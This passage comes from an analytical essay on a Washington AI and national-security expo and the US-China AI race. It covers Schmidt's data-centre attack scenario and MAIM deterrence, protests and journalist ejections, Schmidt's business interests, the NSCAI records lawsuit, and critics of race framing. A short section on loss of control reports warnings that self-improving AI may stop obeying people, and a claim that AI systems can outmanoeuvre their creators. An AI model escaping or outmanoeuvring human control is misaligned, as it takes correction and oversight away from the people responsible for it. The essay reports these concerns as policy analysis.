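This argument does not depend on China being hostile, and Schmidt said he was not suggesting that the Chinese would do this. An American open-weight model with the same abilities would pose much the same problem. Yet later in the session he praised open models from Google and Nvidia because they carry American values. He seems to have had two separate concerns, who can misuse a model and whose values it spreads. Releasing a model openly makes misuse easier even when it helps spread American values.

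### Loss of control

Speakers at the Expo have mentioned loss of control mainly in passing. The IST panellists called for cooperation on the subject in 2026. Scott Siegel, the founder of the combat robot company Turnabot, tried to reassure the public, telling WTOP that robots are "always going to have to have supervision", with a person in control.

Siegel was talking about robots, and may be right about his own, but supervision can be very limited. In his session the same week, Schmidt described how programmers now set goals for a group of AI agents, go home, and check the results in the morning. Those programmers are still supervising the agents in some sense, but nobody is watching if something goes wrong overnight.

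An audience member at that session asked Schmidt why companies talk about human-centred AI when their engineers seem to ignore it. He replied that AI was too important to leave to technical people like him. He said companies use "human alignment" to mean both safety and values. For safety, he gave the example of a model that has learned methods of suicide but directs the user to a hotline. On values, he asked what would happen if models trained in China dominated the world, and said of the alternatives, "I like the US ones."

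In that answer Schmidt did not discuss the harder problem of an advanced system pursuing its own aims, although he knew about it. DataCenterNews reports that at a biotechnology summit in April 2025 he warned that AI able to improve itself "won't have to listen to us anymore". At a conference in Shanghai that July, he called for dialogue on keeping humans in ultimate control of systems that copy themselves or learn on their own, according to the Kyodo News PR Wire press release *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Joins a Fireside Chat at 2025 WAIC*.

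### Schmidt's data-centre scenario

Between those two appearances, Schmidt gave his keynote at the 2025 expo, where he described how competition over AI could lead to an attack. Goldman and Legal Tech Monitor (2025), a legal blog, both summarise the scenario, which has four steps:

1. A rival is about six months behind the leading country. In most kinds of competition, that would be a fairly stable position.
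2. Once AI reaches a certain level of capability, progress accelerates steeply.
3. The leader pulls so far ahead that the rival can never catch up.
4. The rival sees this coming and considers bombing the leader's data centres before it is too late.

The claim that the rival can never catch up is doubtful. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. But the rival might reach the same acceleration six months later, and if progress eventually slowed, it could close the gap. The lead would be permanent only if the leader used it to hold the rival back or if progress kept accelerating. The rival cannot rule out either possibility, though, so fear of permanent defeat might be enough to tempt it to attack.

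Schmidt's answer is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he wrote in March 2025 with Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Goldman mistakenly traces the idea to *The Age of AI*, which Schmidt, Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher published in 2021. Hendrycks discussed *Superintelligence Strategy* later in March 2025 on the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). In *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, Nolan (2025) reported a warning from Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks that treating AI like the wartime project to build the atomic bomb could backfire.

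MAIM borrows from mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, through covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. A government that expects its project to be sabotaged has much less reason to start it. The threat of attack that Schmidt described in the keynote remains under MAIM, which depends on states understanding that threat well enough to avoid provoking an attack.

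In this scenario the danger comes more from the rival's reaction than from the AI itself. The rival would have a reason to attack even if the leader's system obeyed its developers perfectly, so research on keeping AI under control would not remove the danger. An obedient system might alarm the rival more, because the leader could use it more effectively. *Superintelligence Strategy* also treats loss of control as a reason to sabotage a rival's project, since an uncontrolled system could threaten every country. The closest point in the accounts of the keynote is Legal Tech Monitor's remark that AI systems can now outmanoeuvre their creators, which is not part of the four steps.

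Deterrence of this kind also requires each side to know roughly how advanced the other is. The moderator raised this problem with Schmidt at the 2026 session, recalling Cold War fears of a missile gap and asking what happens to deterrence when neither side can count the other's AI by satellite. Schmidt talked about robots and planning, then about the shortage of training data for drones, and never returned to deterrence. The question had become more pressing by then. Schmidt said the latest analysis put China within six months of the United States, roughly the gap he had imagined in the keynote. A year earlier, he had thought China was one to two years behind.

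He did say that an agreement to limit AI would be hard to keep, because each side would gain by running ahead of the other, secretly or even openly. He compared the problem to OPEC, the oil producers' group, whose members are often tempted to pump more than they have agreed. He said countries did not yet have the language to deal with this, and he welcomed the Trump administration's wish to start working on it.

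## What critics say about the security-first framing, and the replies

Reporters and protesters who went to the Expo have objected mainly to how it treats war and to who makes money from it. Policy analysts have mostly criticized the idea of an AI race with China as vague and bad for safety. Most do not mention the Expo, so their arguments apply to it only as far as its speakers rely on that idea.

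### War and its victims

Poulson, who reported on the first two expos, thought that speakers defended the killing of civilians and that hardly anyone challenged them. In 2024 the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US government funds, held a panel about two hours after Karp and Milley spoke about Gaza. According to Poulson, a questioner asked the panellists about those remarks. Moira Whelan of the National Democratic Institute said only that she normally disagreed with how technology companies make decisions and liked being able to tell them so. Her counterpart at the International Republican Institute did not comment.

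Palantir was demonstrating software that matches weapons to targets. When someone asked how it accounted for civilian harm, staff took the demonstration off the screen, although colleagues were presenting the company's work on reducing such harm at the same event. These are a few exchanges at an event with hundreds of speakers, but they suggest that critical questions were unwelcome.

The anti-war group Code Pink and No Tech for Apartheid, which campaigns on Palestine, interrupted the Expo at least five times in June 2025. They disrupted sessions with Schmidt, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Mike Gallagher, Palantir's head of defence. Some protesters had registered more than once so they could get back in. Protesters also demonstrated at Google's booth against its cloud contract with Israel, and Goldman heard people outside Schmidt's keynote chanting "No tech for genocide".

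Olivia DiNucci of Code Pink told Poulson that one aim of the protests was to tell newcomers looking for work that they need not devote their lives to "death and destruction". This audience was well chosen, because much of the Expo is about careers. The protests also frightened at least one speaker, Anne Neuberger, a former US cybersecurity official. After guards dragged a lone protester out of a panel on the American and Israeli militaries' use of AI, she told the audience she was scared as a visibly Jewish American.

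#### The removal of journalists

On 3 June 2025, Palantir turned away one reporter and had conference security remove three more. Caroline Haskins, who had covered the first expo for the Guardian, was taking photographs and notes at Palantir's booth for Wired. When she came back after stepping away briefly, Eliano Younes, Palantir's head of strategic engagement, refused to let her in. He said he would call the police if Wired returned. *Palantir removes journalists watching demonstration* (Roush, 2025) quotes her report, which describes the Expo as free and open to journalists.

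Later that day Jessica Le Masurier of France 24 questioned Palantir's staff on camera about a $30 million change to a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. Palantir had her removed. Poulson and Max Blumenthal of The Grayzone filmed this, and guards then removed them too. SCSP told them its rules forbade filming without explicit permission. All three got back in. By Poulson's account, guards permanently ejected Blumenthal about an hour later, after he asked Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, about his role in loosening limits on killing Palestinian civilians.

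Younes defended himself in a long post on X. Techdirt's *Palantir Continues To Burnish Its Evil Tech Overlord Reputation* paraphrases him as blaming the journalists' unflattering coverage and a reporter's rudeness at a press conference. The paraphrase is openly mocking, so his actual argument may have been stronger. Palantir was also angry at the time about a New York Times report, which it called "blatantly untrue", that the Trump administration had enlisted it to compile data on Americans.

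A company can reasonably decide who enters its booth, and trade fairs commonly have rules about filming, but neither justifies ejecting someone for asking another exhibitor a question. Much of the evidence comes from Poulson, who was not a neutral observer of his own removal, though SCSP's filming rule fits his account of why it happened. The expo did not shut critics out completely. On the last day, after a guard searched his bag for Palestinian flags, Poulson went into a panel and challenged Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, over American information operations, and Montgomery answered him at length.

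Karp replied to the protesters that avoiding war requires strength, which is a serious argument about deterrence. If weak countries invite attack, companies that arm strong ones may save lives. But the protesters were mostly objecting to the war in Gaza, where deterrence had already failed and an army was using its weapons. Karp's argument also does not settle whether companies should disclose what they supply to armies at war. In Poulson's 2024 report, a panellist suggests that such contracts should be public as far as possible, which is compatible with Karp's view about strength.

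### Who profits

The New Republic objected in 2025 that the Expo's warnings about war were also a sales pitch. It cited Driscoll's invitation to get rich and the example of Rhombus Power, which was nearing the end of a five-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and negotiating for another five. On stage, the former defence secretary Christopher Miller held up *Ender's Game*, a novel in which adults trick children into fighting a real war that they think is a simulation. He asked Rhombus for software that could run a thousand versions of an operation in an afternoon. The New Republic concluded that the Expo's product was "remote-controlled mass murder". That is a harsh description of Rhombus's software, though it fits some of the drone makers better.

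Schmidt has much more at stake than most speakers. The timeline below sets his business interests beside his advice at the Expo. It draws on Magill's *Pentagon Backs AI Counter-Drone Startup with $500 Million Deal* (2026), the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025), and Scher's official announcement, *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract* (2026).

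| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Schmidt secretly launches White Stork to build cheap attack drones |
| 2024 | White Stork becomes Project Eagle and develops Merops, a drone that rams other drones |
| June 2025 | In his Expo keynote, Schmidt asks for government money for drone companies |
| July 2025 | As chief executive of Swift Beat, he agrees to supply Ukraine with drones at cost price |
| Early 2026 | Project Eagle becomes Perennial Autonomy and wins a $5.2 million Pentagon contract |
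| April 2026 | Driscoll tells Congress that the Army has bought 13,000 Merops |
| May 2026 | At The Exchange, Schmidt says the US should spend more on automated weapons |
| 19 May 2026 | A Pentagon task force awards Perennial a three-year contract worth up to $500 million |

The Army's 13,000 Merops cost about $195 million, based on the price of roughly $15,000 each that DefenseScoop reports. The last contract came ten days after the 2026 expo closed, but a deal of that size takes longer to arrange, and nothing suggests that the Expo produced it. The Army also had a good reason to buy Merops, which costs less than the Iranian drone it destroys, the Shahed. Army Times' *Pentagon inks $500 million deal with Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone tech* (2026) puts the price of a Shahed at $30,000 to $50,000. Defenders usually pay far more than attackers in this kind of fighting. It is less clear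 how well Merops worked in the Middle East, because the company declined to tell DefenseScoop.

Schmidt may well be right about drones, but an audience hearing him recommend them cannot easily separate his judgement from his interest.

People made the same complaint about Schmidt's time at NSCAI. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) lists his investments in AI companies, including an early and substantial one in Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the military. His ethics disclosure form was 38 pages long, while such forms are usually a dozen pages at most, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2021). A CNBC investigation, reposted by Newsio, found no indication that he broke any ethics rules and noted that Congress had designed the commission to include people from industry. But an ethics expert told CNBC that his investments in AI start-ups were a conflict of interest.

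In 2019 Schmidt's family foundation also put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds into Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI holdings. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* (April 2024) contrasts this investment with his warnings about Chinese AI, and adds that his staff asked NSCAI employees to suggest people he could meet privately in China. SCSP declined to comment.

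The request to government staff is more serious because federal ethics rules bar officials from using subordinates' working time for personal purposes. The investment is awkward, but it also complicates the charge that he exaggerates the threat for profit, because worse US–China relations would help his drone business but probably hurt his Chinese holdings.

#### The lawsuit over NSCAI's records

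EPIC's main complaint about NSCAI was secrecy. In its first year the commission received more than 100 briefings and held dozens of meetings, none of them open to the public. EPIC asked for the commission's records in 2019 and sued that September. Its *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) named Schmidt and Bajraktari as defendants in their official roles.

The judge refused EPIC an immediate order but later ruled for it twice, according to EPIC's history of the case. In December 2019 he decided that the Freedom of Information Act covered NSCAI, which then had to release records on request. NSCAI argued that the law on federal advisory committees could not also apply to it, but in June 2020 the judge rejected that argument and ordered the commission to announce its meetings and open them to the public. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records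 Dispute Resolved* (2021) reports that the two sides settled in July 2021. The commissioners had approved their final report four months earlier.

EPIC proved that the commission had been too secretive, but not that its members' investments had shaped its advice. EPIC also criticised the advice for proposing no binding limits on how the government may use AI, though it acknowledged the safeguards that the commissioners had recommended.

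Winters calls SCSP "a privatized version of the AI Commission", and neither of those laws applies to a private think tank. The public access EPIC won therefore ended when the commission closed, even though many of the same people carried on its work.

SCSP's best reply is that the Expo is open. Bajraktari told Goldman that Washington makes technology policy without being a technology city, and that the Expo is meant to bring companies, universities and government together. Officials need to understand what they regulate and buy. Goldman saw "soft lobbying" everywhere at the 2025 expo, where Tesla demonstrated self-driving cars while Elon Musk was pressing lawmakers over the rules for them, but she could see it because anyone could walk in. Reporters rarely get to watch officials and contractors talk in private meetings. But people can attend for free and still not learn what a speaker owns.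 Schmidt could fix that fairly easily by naming his holdings whenever he advises the Pentagon on what to buy.

### What winning would mean

The two countries may not be competing for the same thing. In Brookings' podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), its China specialists discussed why the two governments' strategies differ so much, with the United States ahead in software and AI agents and China ahead in physical AI, such as robots. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's choices partly to Beijing's policy and partly to constraints on Chinese industry. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races, including those to invent, to adopt AI in national security, to adopt it across the economy and to shape the technology other countries use. They want the United States to compete,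 but think reaching the frontier first is not enough. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* goes further and argues that neither country can achieve real dominance.

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) makes the most useful version of this criticism. In CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (September 2026), he argues that developing and deploying better AI is only the beginning, and that a country needs two more things to benefit from it:

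- a specific competitive advantage, which may turn out to be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive;
- a "theory of victory", meaning an account of how that advantage leads to success although an adversary is trying to prevent it.

An American model might, for example, find enemy ships faster than a Chinese one, but the Navy would gain little if it had too few missiles to fire at them or if the enemy learned to use decoys. Lohn expects AI to be decisive in some cases, but he thinks bottlenecks and countermeasures will limit the number of such cases, and any lead may be too small and brief to produce many. He sorts theories of victory into six categories. The United States has relied mainly on dominance, or imposing its will on a weaker competitor, and has also used denial, for instance through export controls. Another category is cooperation, where both sides gain.

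None of these analysts is writing about the Expo, and some speakers there agree with them. The 2026 IST panel made a similar point about the spread of AI through the economy. But the criticism applies to keynote speakers who call for speed without saying what a lead would achieve.

Bajraktari gave a partial answer on 5 October 2026, at a Harvard forum with Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that both thought the United States was ahead in the most advanced models. Sullivan put the lead at about six months, while Bajraktari called the race increasingly "neck and neck". Bajraktari said China takes a technology, builds it at home, scales it up and sells it very cheaply around the world, as it did with 5G, drones and solar panels. He thought it was now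 doing the same with open-weight models.

Saying that the lead is narrow doesn't explain what the lead is for. His account of Chinese industry is stronger because it describes a specific way to lose, in which American companies invent something and Chinese companies take the market. But this is the same manufacturing problem as with the racing drones, and hardly a reason to hurry the next AI model. He proposed that the United States and its allies build a common set of technologies, which addresses the problem more directly. In effect, he accepts much of what Kahl and Mitre say.

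Sullivan credited the American lead largely to chips. He said China makes only about 4 per cent as many as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 per cent. If those figures are roughly right, enforcing the existing controls could do more for the lead than most of the new spending speakers at the Expo ask for.

### Safety and cooperation

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were among the first to argue that talk of an AI race is itself dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they warned that competitors might cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict would rise. A more recent essay on Lawfare, a website about national security law, argues that the race framing rewards speed over caution and makes every policy choice a race that one side must lose. It also says that AI has few of the network effects that would let the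 first company to market keep its position. The essay accepts that American superiority brings marginal benefits, but argues that they don't justify exempting AI from the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to other technologies.

There is some evidence of corner-cutting, though it concerns data centres more than AI models. *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026) transcribes a panel held at Johns Hopkins University on 11 September 2026. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told the panel that a data centre in Memphis had seriously harmed people living nearby because officials had rushed the permits. She said that rules to protect residents already existed, but officials had set them aside to support AI. Hendrix had asked the panel to leave China out of the question, so Duffy's example supports the claim that haste did harm, but not that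 rivalry with China caused the haste.

Sullivan accepted the need to stay ahead, but told the Harvard audience that perhaps the most important race was to avoid "a race to the bottom", in which neither country takes steps on safety because each is so intent on beating the other. He also disagreed with Senator Ted Cruz, who has argued that killer robots, if they must exist, should be American. Sullivan thought guardrails could eventually speed innovation by giving a sceptical public a reason to trust AI.

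SCSP's leaders have at times dismissed such guardrails. Schmidt said in 2021 that the government should wait "until something bad happens" before regulating, and in 2023 that a proposed six-month pause in developing new models would "simply benefit China". Winters notes that an SCSP blog post from around 2022 attributed protective regulation to "virtue signaling". Schmidt has since said much more about the dangers of AI, so these remarks may not reflect his current view.

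The best reply to this objection is that an American lead gives developers time for safety work. A company that is six months ahead can spend up to six months testing a model without falling behind, while one that is level with its rival has to choose between testing and losing. The argument has some force, particularly for anyone who expects Chinese developers to be less careful. But a lead improves safety only if the developer uses it for testing rather than to move faster, and if the race is neck and neck, as Bajraktari says, there is little time to use.

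Export controls widen the American lead by slowing China down, without requiring American companies to hurry. Faster development also widens the lead, but it leaves less time for the testing that the lead was supposed to allow. Someone who wants the lead for the sake of safety should therefore prefer export controls, though they may make China less willing to cooperate.

The hardest part of the disagreement is whether China would respond to American restraint. On the CFR podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says one of the biggest misunderstandings in the subject is that China would race on and win if the United States slowed down. The diplomatic evidence from 2026 is mixed. In a podcast recorded in Geneva that July, Brookings (2026) discussed how the two countries could avoid an unintended conflict. R. David Edelman of MIT said that if anything united the two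 countries, it was anxiety about what AI could do to their national security. President Trump and President Xi planned to meet in late September.

In October, however, Sullivan said he did not think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", a phrase that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had used in July to mean deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. His assessment supports those who doubt that China would match a unilateral American slowdown. It does not rule out more modest agreements, such as ways for the two militaries to communicate in a crisis, in which each side would give up much less. Sullivan expected that the two governments would eventually have to negotiate.
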